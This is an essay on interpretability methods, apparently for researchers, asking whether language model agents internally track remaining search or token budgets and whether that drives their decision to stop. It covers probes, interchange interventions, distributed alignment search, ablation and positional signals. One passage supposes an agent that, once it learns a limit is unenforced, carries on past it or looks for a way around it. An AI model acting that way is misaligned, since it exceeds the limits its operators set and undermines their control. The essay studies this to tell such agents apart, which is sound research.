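# Do AI models internally track remaining time and budget, and does this drive their decision to stop?

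## What a model could track about its limits, and what it could do with it

A language model agent is a program that sets a language model to work on a task over many steps and lets it call tools, such as a web search. Whoever runs the agent usually limits the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes), steps, tool calls or minutes it may use. Suppose an agent may make ten searches to answer a research question, but writes up its answer after eight. An internal count of the two remaining searches may or may not have influenced that decision. Researchers can look for such a count in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. If they find it, they still have to work out what it does, since a model could use it to ration its searches, to predict a cut-off, or as a reason to stop.

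### How a transformer writes, and how it stops

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these scores, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

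A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds its own result, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling) as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has added its part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever one layer has written persists until another layer deletes it. If an early layer works out that eight searches have gone, later layers can pick that up without repeating the count. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so a count can sit there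 beside a great deal else.

The model also ends an answer by choosing a token. When it produces the end token, the software stops generating text. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have another token that closes the reasoning. An agent can also write a tool call, and the surrounding software (the harness) then runs the search, appends the result and starts the model again. In the running case, the model stops searching after the eighth result because it scores the opening of a final answer higher than a ninth call. When that answer is complete, it gives the end token a high score. Any internal quantity that drives the decision to stop must affect these scores.

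A limit outside the model can also end its response. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes a cap on output tokens that truncates the response. The software labels a truncated response differently from one that the model ended itself.

### Four quantities

The elapsed count is the number of searches the agent has used so far, here eight. The remaining allowance is the imposed limit minus the elapsed count, here 10 − 8 = 2.

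The remaining output length is the number of tokens that the model will still write before it ends its answer on its own. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as r_t = T − t at position t of a completion of length T. The paper excludes completions that hit a length cap, so r_t does not involve an imposed limit.

The halting forecast is a model's internal estimate of whether and when something outside it will cut it off. In the running example, the estimated chance of a cutoff can be close to zero because the agent is about to answer without searching again.

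Each of the four can move while the other three stay put. The figures below are invented for the running case.

| What differs | Searches used | Allowance left | Tokens the model will still write | Forecast of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: eight of ten used, answer about to begin | 8 | 2 | 600 | unlikely |
| The agent has used eighteen of twenty | 18 | 2 | 600 | unlikely |
| The user raises the limit from ten to twenty | 8 | 12 | 600 | unlikely |
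| The last result contradicts an earlier one, and the answer must explain why | 8 | 2 | 1,500 | unlikely |
| A notice announces that the server will shut down within seconds | 8 | 2 | 600 | near certain |

In the last row, 600 is what the model would write if nothing interrupted it.

Anthropic lets developers change a token budget partway through a task, for example when the user broadens the request. But in many experiments the limit never changes, so the elapsed count and the remaining allowance carry the same information. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent learning from rewards needs only the elapsed time if the time limit never varies. To distinguish a model that tracks "eight used" from one that tracks "two left", a study therefore has to vary the limit rather than give every agent exactly ten searches.

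The halting forecast depends on what happens when the budget reaches zero. This differs considerably between harnesses, so the same remaining count, such as "two left", can have different consequences. In *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning under shared budgets, the software blocks further counted actions once the budget is gone but still lets the agent submit its work. The outcome is worse in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026). According to its prompts, if the agent has not finished in time, the system submits the latest output from one of its workers, which may not be the answer the agent would have chosen. Anthropic's task budget is only advisory, and the model may overrun it.

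A model could forecast an ending without keeping a count. Pardo and colleagues consider an agent that trains under a time limit but receives no information about time. It can only register the limit as a chance that the episode will end from its current state. If it stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, that chance appears to be 1/T at every step. In a ten-step episode, it appears to be one in ten at both the second step and the ninth.

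### Printed counters and computed ones

Many harnesses show the agent how much of its budget remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, use a "Budget Tracker" that adds a status block after every tool response, listing the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a similar line that some Claude models receive after each tool call, showing, for example, that the conversation has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors, do not receive that line, but if a developer gives them a task budget, the server inserts a running countdown.

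If the prompt doesn't state how many calls remain, the model has to work it out. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) presents the same budget both ways. The explicit version gives the number of calls left. The implicit version gives a total of $10,000, a price X per call and the number n of calls made so far, so the model has to compute the remainder, ⌊(10,000 − X·n)/X⌋. In the running example, each call costs $1,000, so eight calls have used $8,000 and the remaining $2,000 buys two more. If the prompt also left out n, the agent would have to count the searches in its own transcript.

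That last route can fail because harnesses for long tasks often replace old messages with a summary, which may remove the searches the agent would have counted. Anthropic's documentation describes the same problem for its own server. After a developer's software rewrites the history, the server has no record of how much of the budget the agent had already used, so the developer has to supply the remaining amount.

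Limits in minutes are even harder to track. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time, so it must infer the time from something else or get it from a clock in its context. A clock may not be enough. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents work for as long as a user asks, notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps.

If the context contains "2 remaining", a "2" in the model's activations a few tokens later may only reflect the printed digit. The same finding is much better evidence that the model keeps a tally when the context contains only eight scattered searches and a limit of ten in the opening instructions. An experimenter could also add a status line showing five searches left after the model has used eight of ten, then check whether the activations and behaviour follow the printed number or the computed one.

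### Reading the activations and changing them

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that tracks an identifiable property, such as "few searches left". Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour associated with that property.

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a quantity from the activations of a model whose weights are frozen. In the running example, the researcher would collect many transcripts, record the residual stream at some point in each, and fit a linear function that outputs the number of searches left. A low error would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues class probes as correlational until someone intervenes on the activations. Every search also lengthens the transcript, so a probe that predicts "two left" may be detecting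 little more than the length of the text.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations during generation. A researcher might add a vector for "few searches left" after an agent's third search and watch whether the agent stops early. If it does, the vector affects stopping, though perhaps not by changing the model's estimate of its budget. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a steering vector can activate an unintended correlated feature, and that its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts.

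An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from another. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the two inputs the base and the source. Suppose the base is an agent that has used eight of its ten searches, and the source is the same agent after three. The researcher runs both, copies one piece of the source's internal state into the base, and lets the base continue. If it then keeps searching as though it had seven searches left, that piece encodes the count and the model uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines the operation and makes it central to its theory of what interpretability research can claim. The advantage over steering is that an interchange intervention inserts values the model itself produced, whereas an added vector can push the activations to values they never take in normal use.

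### Four uses of "two left"

Even if a model tracks its remaining time or budget, that may not affect its decision to stop. Liu and colleagues found that agents without a tracker often finished with most of a large budget unused, because they judged their answer good enough or thought they were stuck. If the remaining amount does affect the decision, it could do so in four ways.

The simplest use is pacing. The agent can spread out or shorten its work to fit the remaining budget, for example by saving its last two searches for the claims that most need checking. Pacing doesn't necessarily make the agent stop sooner. With a budget of ten searches, an agent that Liu and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.87 searches without the budget tracker and 8.48 with it, and the tracker raised its accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 percent.

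The agent could also use the number to make a halting forecast. It might save a draft at the eighth search, for example, because it expects the harness to end the run after the tenth. It would make an eleventh search if it learned that the call would go through. An agent that has the figures may still forecast badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to bound their remaining budget at every step and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish, and found them consistently over-optimistic.

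An agent with a stopping preference ranks ending at ten searches above running past it, even when an eleventh is possible and useful. "Preference" here means a disposition that shows up in choices, and implies nothing about feelings. The difference matters for agents that work for hours with little supervision, because an agent that wants to respect its limit will keep to it when nobody enforces it, while one that only expects to run into the limit may carry on, or look for a way around it, once it learns that the barrier is gone.

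The fourth possibility is a stopping habit. If low counters and final answers often appeared together in training, a low counter may trigger the final answer directly. An agent with this habit doesn't consider whether anyone will enforce the limit or how much another search would help.

Training could plausibly produce any of these, and small choices in training can affect which one results. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two signals that an episode is over: termination, when the task itself has ended, and truncation, when a time limit interrupted it. In its example, a racing car stops after a set number of laps. If the signal is termination, the car should learn to drive for exactly that many laps. If it is truncation, the learning algorithm credits the car with the rewards it could still have collected, and the car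 learns to drive as though the race went on. The race stops at the same point either way, just as all four kinds of search agent might stop at the tenth search. Distinguishing the agents requires a decision model that varies enforcement and the value of further work separately.

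## What would separate a stopping preference from a forecast of being halted

Suppose the search agent has used all ten of its searches but has not yet submitted an answer. It can submit now, or it can try an eleventh search first. Four numbers are enough for a rough model of this choice. Let p be the agent's own estimate of the chance that the harness enforces the limit. G is what the agent gains from continuing if the harness allows it, c is what it loses if the harness cuts it off with the work unsubmitted, and L is its dislike of running past the limit, which puts a number on the stopping preference. Submitting now counts as zero. Continuing yields G − L with probability 1 − p and costs c with probability p, so it beats stopping when

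(1 − p)(G − L) − pc > 0.

In this example, G = 4 and c = 10. A pure forecaster has L = 0, so an overrun matters to it only if it loses its work. A limit-valuer has L = 6. If both put the chance of enforcement, p, at 0.9, continuing scores 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.6 for the forecaster and 0.1 × (4 − 6) − 0.9 × 10 = −9.2 for the limit-valuer, so both submit. If both are sure that the eleventh search will go through, p = 0 and the scores are +4 and −2, so the forecaster searches again and the limit-valuer submits.

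A simple test is to tell the agent that nobody enforces the limit and see whether it continues. But p is the agent's belief, which may not match what the experimenter announces. With these numbers, a forecaster continues only if p is below G/(G + c) = 4/14, or about 0.29. If it reads the announcement but still gives a cut-off a 30 percent chance, continuing scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so it submits, just as a limit-valuer would. The experimenter can avoid this problem by lowering c. If the harness saves a draft after every step and submits it after a cut-off, the agent loses nothing by being interrupted. A forecaster should then continue at any p below 1, while the limit-valuer's score for continuing stays negative. The experimenter could also change the forecast inside the network, which doesn't require the agent to believe an announcement.

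Pacing can also look like a stopping preference. An agent that planned its work around ten searches has little left to do after the tenth, so G is close to zero and it submits regardless of L. The experimenter therefore has to create useful work late in the run, for instance by making the tenth result contradict the fourth.

The stopping habit doesn't depend on any of the four numbers, since a low remaining allowance triggers the final answer directly. At p = 0 and G = 4, an agent with the habit and the limit-valuer both submit. If G rises to 20, perhaps because the whole answer depends on a point that one more search would settle, the limit-valuer's score becomes 20 − 6 = +14 and it searches again, while the agent with the habit still submits. But L could be higher than 6. A strict limit-valuer, for which L exceeds any G, also submits at G = 20, so raising the value of further work cannot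 distinguish it from an agent with the habit.

A shutdown notice might distinguish a strict limit-valuer from an agent that stops at low counts out of habit. Suppose the agent has seven searches left and learns that the server is about to go down. Another search would not break the limit, so L drops out of the sum, and a strict limit-valuer with p = 0.9 scores another search at −8.6 and submits at once. An agent with only the habit keeps searching, because the habit responds only to a low allowance. An agent could also combine a competent forecast of shutdowns with a habit of stopping at low counts. To detect that combination, the user could leave "0 left" on display but explain that the figure was a guess and that extra searches are welcome. The strict limit-valuer then continues because it has no limit to keep to, while the agent with the habit still stops in response to the counter.

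### The causal diagram and its predictions

A causal model gives each variable an equation that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces one of those equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out formally. In these terms, the remaining allowance could affect the stop decision by four routes:

- remaining allowance → halting forecast → value of continuing → stop (a forecast of being halted)
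- remaining allowance → value of continuing → stop (a stopping preference: with none left, another search costs L)
- remaining allowance → stop (a stopping habit)
- remaining allowance → pace of work → value of further work → value of continuing → stop (pacing)

The halting forecast also depends on the harness's enforcement rules, and the value of further work depends on the state of the draft. A real model may use several routes at once, so the question is how much each contributes.

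The table shows what the hypotheses predict if a researcher changes one internal variable and holds the others fixed, with c = 10 throughout.

| Changed inside the model | Held fixed | Pure forecaster (L = 0) | Limit-valuer (L = 6) | Strict limit-valuer | Stopping habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting forecast, 0.9 to 0 | None left, G = 4 | Switches to continuing | Still stops | Still stops | Still stops |
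| Remaining allowance, 0 to 7 | Forecast 0, G = 4 | Continues before and after | Switches to continuing | Switches to continuing | Switches to continuing |
| Remaining allowance, 0 to 7 | Forecast 0.9, G = 4 | Still stops | Still stops | Still stops | Switches to continuing |
| Value of further work, 4 to 20 | Forecast 0, none left | Continues before and after | Switches to continuing | Still stops | Still stops |

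An agent that only paces its work, without forecasting a cut-off or minding an overrun, continues in every row. Pacing would otherwise have used up the value of further work, but the researcher has held that value fixed. Raising the allowance while keeping the forecast at 0.9 isolates the habit, and is the internal counterpart of the shutdown notice.

These predictions are about what the model decides, and predicting its probability of stopping takes more care. Lowering the forecast from 0.9 to 0 raises the pure forecaster's score by 12.6, but it also raises the limit-valuer's by 7.2, because a limit-valuer can also lose unsubmitted work. If a model's chance of stopping varies smoothly with the score, that chance would fall in both cases. A fall therefore shows that the model uses a forecast, but not whether it also has a preference. Testing for the preference requires holding the forecast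 at zero and changing the allowance, which should not affect a pure forecaster.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping parts of a network's state

Behavioural experiments change these variables only indirectly, through what the agent reads. An interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from a source run into a base run, could in principle set each variable separately. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables, match each variable to some part of the network, and make the same swap in the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network, the two outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which they agree.

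Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, which could stand for "searches remain" and "further work is useful", and it should answer yes only if both are 1. The network computes two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It always answers correctly. For the inputs 0 and 1, the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, which gives −1.2 and so a no. If h₁ carried the first input, replacing it with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1, should switch the answer to yes. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still a no, so h₁ does not carry the first input.

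The algorithm is still correct. The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so h₁ and h₂ each carry a mixture of them. If the researcher undoes this rotation in the hidden vector, swaps one coordinate and reapplies the rotation, every swap gives the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds such a rotation by gradient descent. A search agent's halting forecast is unlikely to be encoded in a single neuron, so swapping it would require a method like DAS.

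In the closest worked example to the stopping problem, *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, a price and two bounds, and told it to say yes only if the price lay between them. They described four algorithms for the task. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound, and the second has a variable for each bound. The third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval, and the fourth passes the whole interval along as one variable. All four always give the right answer, so the model's answers alone can't distinguish between them.

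Swapping activations between prompts helped distinguish the algorithms Alpaca might use for price tagging. Alpaca got 85 percent of the questions right, and interchange accuracy reached or exceeded that figure for the two algorithms that check bounds, but peaked at around 72 percent for the midpoint and interval algorithms. A random rotation, used as a baseline in place of the learned one, scored about 50 percent for the bound-checking algorithms and 60 percent for the others. A poor hypothesis can therefore score around 72 percent, well above its own baseline, so a similar score for "the model forecasts a cut-off" would be weak support unless the rival hypotheses did worse. Price tagging is also much easier to study than stopping, because the prompt contains every number the model needs and the answer is one token.

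### How to run the test on a stopping decision

The prompts have to vary four things independently: the remaining allowance, whether the limit is enforced, how complete the task is, and the value of further work. With two levels of each, there are sixteen combinations. Every transcript could contain ten searches, with a limit of ten in half of them and seventeen in the other half. The remaining allowance is then zero or seven, while the elapsed count and the length of the text stay the same. For enforcement, the model is told in the opening instructions either that the harness ends the run at any call over the limit or that such calls go through. For completion, the draft either covers every part of the question or leaves one out. For the value of further work, the last search either confirms the draft or casts doubt on it. Completion and value have to be varied separately because a complete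 draft can still contain an error worth fixing.

Before examining the model's internals, the researcher should check that it behaves consistently across these prompts, because there has to be a stable behaviour to explain. Wu and colleagues limited the gap between their two price bounds to $2.50–$7.50 because Alpaca made errors outside that range.

The next step is to choose where to swap. The natural place is the residual stream at the last token before the agent commits to either a final answer or a tool call, at several layers in turn. For a single direction v of length one, the swap is

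h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

The dot product v·h measures how far an activation extends along v. The formula replaces the base run's value along v with the source run's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For a larger subspace, it swaps the values along several directions at once. Gradient descent adjusts the direction until the model's choices after the swap match those the hypothesis predicts.

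The choice of pairs matters because DAS can match the network to a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In the stopping case, a researcher who only pairs a base that stops with a source that continues may just find a direction that means "continue".

Some pairs avoid this because both runs stop, but for different reasons. For example, the base could be an agent with useful work left and a strict harness, so p = 0.9 and G = 4. The source could be an agent whose harness allows extra calls but which has nothing left to do, so p = 0 and G = 0. If the researcher copies only the source's halting forecast into the base, a pure forecaster now has p = 0 and G = 4, scores +4, and searches again, although neither original run did. If the direction instead copied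 the source's decision, the base would still stop. It would be better still to fit the direction on a different question, such as whether the harness will accept an eleventh call, and then test it on the decision to stop.

Holding the other variables fixed takes an extra step. Suppose the model computes the allowance in layer 10 and the halting forecast in layer 20. Swapping the allowance at layer 10 will normally also change the forecast. To prevent this, the researcher records the forecast's coordinates at layer 20 in an undisturbed base run and writes them back in after the swap. *Causal Abstraction* provides for this with recursive interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have under another interchange intervention. The procedure assumes that the two variables occupy separate parts of the activations. Interchange accuracy in general rests on this assumption,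 and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that real networks may not satisfy it. If the allowance and the forecast share a direction at every layer, no swap of this kind can change one without changing the other.

The last step is to measure the result, most simply by subtracting the model's score for the token that opens a tool call from its score for the token that opens a final answer. This difference is the log-odds of stopping if only those two options are counted, so a difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of stopping. Letting the run continue and counting further searches is also sensible, because an agent can open a final answer, write that it needs to check something, and then call the tool.

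A model might forecast cut-offs when the prompt describes the harness and rely on habit when it does not. Its average interchange accuracy would then be middling and could hide the difference. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking at pairs of inputs individually, then finding subsets of inputs on which every swap succeeds. For stopping, those subsets might be more informative than the average because they would show when the model forecasts and when it relies on habit.

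### Controls

Any sufficiently large disturbance may change when an agent stops, so the researcher should repeat each swap along random directions, scaled to move the activation the same distance. Another check is to search for the variable at a token where it cannot exist yet. Wu and colleagues trained their method on the token just before the price began, when Alpaca had no price to compare. The equivalent here is a token before the agent has read the limit.

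Copied numerals are harder to rule out. Geiger and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They identified a subspace that seemed to record whether the first word entails the second, and swapping it worked every time. But the subspace split into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so the model had stored the two words side by side without a separate record of the relation between them.

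An apparent representation of "none left" could also be two stored numbers, ten used and a limit of ten, which a later layer may or may not subtract. Transcripts with ten of ten and twenty of twenty searches used have the same remainder but different numerals, so if the model represents the remainder itself, swapping that representation between them should change nothing. Including an irrelevant number, such as the seven in a question about seven countries, also helps test whether the supposed representation of the allowance responds to numbers unrelated to the budget.

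An agent that has used most of its searches has usually done most of its work, and hard questions use up more searches, so the remaining budget is confounded with progress and difficulty. Researchers can remove much of this confounding by varying task completion and search allowance independently, and they can remove differences in difficulty by using the same question in the base and source runs. They can also ask the agent, after the swap, which parts of the question remain open. If its answer differs from the one it gives without the swap, the swap has changed its representation of the task as well as of the limit.

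A false status line can test whether an internal count drives the decision to stop. Suppose an agent has used all ten of its searches, but the status line shows seven left. If the internal quantity is still zero and the agent keeps searching because of the status line, the agent has a real count that does not drive this decision. If both the quantity and the decision follow the status line, the result is no evidence of a separate tally.

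### Probes that read information the model does not use

Finding the allowance with a probe would take much less work than any of this, but the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers gave every training example the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to detect it in the resulting model. In another, researchers repeatedly trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech and removed what each probe had found. This did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much, even when probes had predicted the property accurately beforehand. In a third, changing activations with the help of a probe for grammatical number improved a model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that the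 model used the information that probe had found. So a probe sometimes finds information the model uses, but researchers cannot tell from the probe's accuracy alone whether it has done so.

A probe's high score may not even reflect the model's activations very well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, then trained the same probes on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but raised its part-of-speech score by only a tenth of a point. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which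 was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

A probe for a model's remaining allowance needs a control for position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for the number of searches left could use the same design by shuffling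 the labels among transcripts of equal length. If the probe did no better than the shuffled control, it would be detecting transcript length rather than searches left.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because random labels create an unnatural task, in which a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy for a word outside the training data is to guess the most common label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. These objections mostly concern ranking probes by a single number. They have little bearing on the shuffle within equal lengths, because its purpose is to rule out one specific alternative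 explanation.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A successful swap is better evidence than a successful probe, but it can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit does the copying. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

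Suppose x is the number of searches left, with one left in the base run and five in the source. Swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second units also gives 5, because the hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. But the third unit, which carries the count, is still 1. The output changed because the first unit's correlation with x, which normally has no effect, moved the second unit away from zero and activated a path that the network never uses.

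They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP's activations that cut the score gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent. The reduction fell to 13.5 percent when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, and swapping the MLP's entire activation widened the gap by 8 percent. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 cut the gap by 140.7 percent, which on average reverses the preference between the names, and still cut it by 127.5 percent after a comparable removal.

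In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and it fails. After the removal, a swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Activations that vary with the input will usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound direction may include some of those too. The suspicious MLP direction also changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A large percentage cut in the score gap can reflect a very small change. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

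The two teams disagree less than it seems. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task, they got an interchange accuracy of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original 74.8 and 4.2. Both teams would trust the residual-stream direction but would not base an explanation on the MLP one. For stopping, this favours swaps in the residual stream, training on many varied pairs, and tests on tasks not used to find the direction. A study should also report how often the agent searched again, along with the change in log-odds. The removal test seems useful as a warning sign but cannot settle the matter by itself.

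### Unnatural states and overly flexible maps

Swaps insert only naturally occurring values, a restriction that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats as defining a distinct kind of test. But swapping one subspace combines part of one run with the rest of another, and the model may never produce that combination naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared patched activations with natural ones for three common methods, including DAS, and found that all three pushed activations away from their usual distribution, even where the behaviour matched the prediction. The sixteen prompt types partly address this problem because they include natural cases for comparison. For example, some have a zero allowance with no enforcement, so the researcher can check whether a base run that has received a "not enforced" forecast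 resembles them in its activations and in what the agent does next.

A more basic objection is that, with enough freedom in how variables are matched to activations, a researcher could "find" a halting forecast in a model that has none. DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no restriction on the map, any algorithm can match any network perfectly. In its experiments, near-perfect interchange accuracy appeared even in randomly initialised networks, which had not learned the task. Testing on new data would not have exposed the problem, since the maps worked there too.

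The usual reply is to keep the map linear, which has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly, although some linear features need more than one dimension. But this covers only the cases found so far, most of which were found with linear methods. It would also be prudent to run the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the halting forecast turns up there, the flexibility of the map has produced it.

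### When removing a component changes nothing

Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on some other input. If removing the supposed allowance leaves the agent's stopping unchanged, the allowance may still normally play a part, because other components can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated in models recalling facts, another increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation imperfect and noisy, but often large enough to mask the importance of the missing component. A search agent could have similar backups, such as a tally of its own searches and a copy of the printed counter.

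*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that the network repairs anything. It argues that some components in the intact model already write against the output of others. When an ablation shrinks that output, these components write less, which cushions the effect. On the sentence task with the two names, all seven attention heads that the paper could reach and that followed its predicted relation behaved this way.

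Either account makes a null result from a full ablation hard to interpret. The researcher can instead weaken the allowance signal in steps and record how the stop log-odds and the other components respond at each step. If the agent might have backups, swapping the tally and the printed counter together is a better test than swapping either alone.

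## Position, counting and timing signals in earlier networks and trained agents

An elapsed count is probably the easiest of the four quantities for a network to learn, and by 2016 researchers had found something like one in translation systems. Most of the work on such counts predates 2025 and used models much smaller than current agents. The researchers usually wanted to handle longer texts or compare networks with brains, and they rarely considered budgets. Their work is still a useful baseline, because if networks learn a count from almost any training, finding one in an agent is weak evidence about why the agent stops.

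### How position enters a transformer

An attention head mixes the vectors of the tokens it can attend to, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. This operation does not account for token order, so designers usually add position information. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared models that use one of three common position encodings with models that use none. Learned embeddings give each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first layer. Sinusoidal embeddings are added in the same way, but their values are fixed in advance by sine and cosine functions of different frequencies. ALiBi leaves the token vectors unchanged and lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

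With either kind of embedding, the residual stream contains the token's position before the first layer has computed anything, so a probe that reads it there has only recovered the designers' input. The models without an encoding are more interesting, because they did almost as well. On held-out text from the Pile, a large English collection, the version with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned embeddings, 12.93 for sinusoidal ones and 12.51 for ALiBi. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

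Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe at each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but position became readable within four layers. By the middle layer, the probe did about as well as on the model with learned embeddings. The probe had a hidden layer, which can inflate a score through memorising. That is unlikely here, because a probe that could work out a token's position from its identity would also have done so at the first layer.

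The position signal likely comes from the causal mask, which keeps each token from attending to later ones. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so token 5 can attend to five tokens. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model infers this number, which gives it the position. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and only the first token has a 1 along some direction while all the others have a 0. At position t, the head's output along that direction is 1/t, or 0.2 at the fifth token and 0.1 at the tenth. A later layer can convert this into a position, but this gets harder further into the text because the value changes less between tokens. From token 500 to token 501, it only falls from 0.002 to about 0.001996. The probe's predictions also became less precise further into the text, as expected from such a signal. *Position Information Emerges in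 Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a mechanism based on the similarity of nearby embeddings.

To test the conjecture, Haviv and colleagues trained a masked language model, which fills in missing words and has no causal mask. Attention runs in both directions, so every token can attend to the same number of others. The model's perplexity was 147.18 without position encodings and about 4 with any of the three encodings, which is good evidence that the causal mask supplies the position information.

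They also picked a random token and shuffled everything before it, which raised the model's average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. They take this to show that the model uses its positional information. The result shows that the model depends on word order, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses a running count, because shuffling leaves the number of preceding tokens unchanged.

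### Neurons that respond to position

Individual neurons can also carry position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded whether each neuron in the MLPs was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. If f_p is how often a neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall, its mutual information with position is

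I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ],

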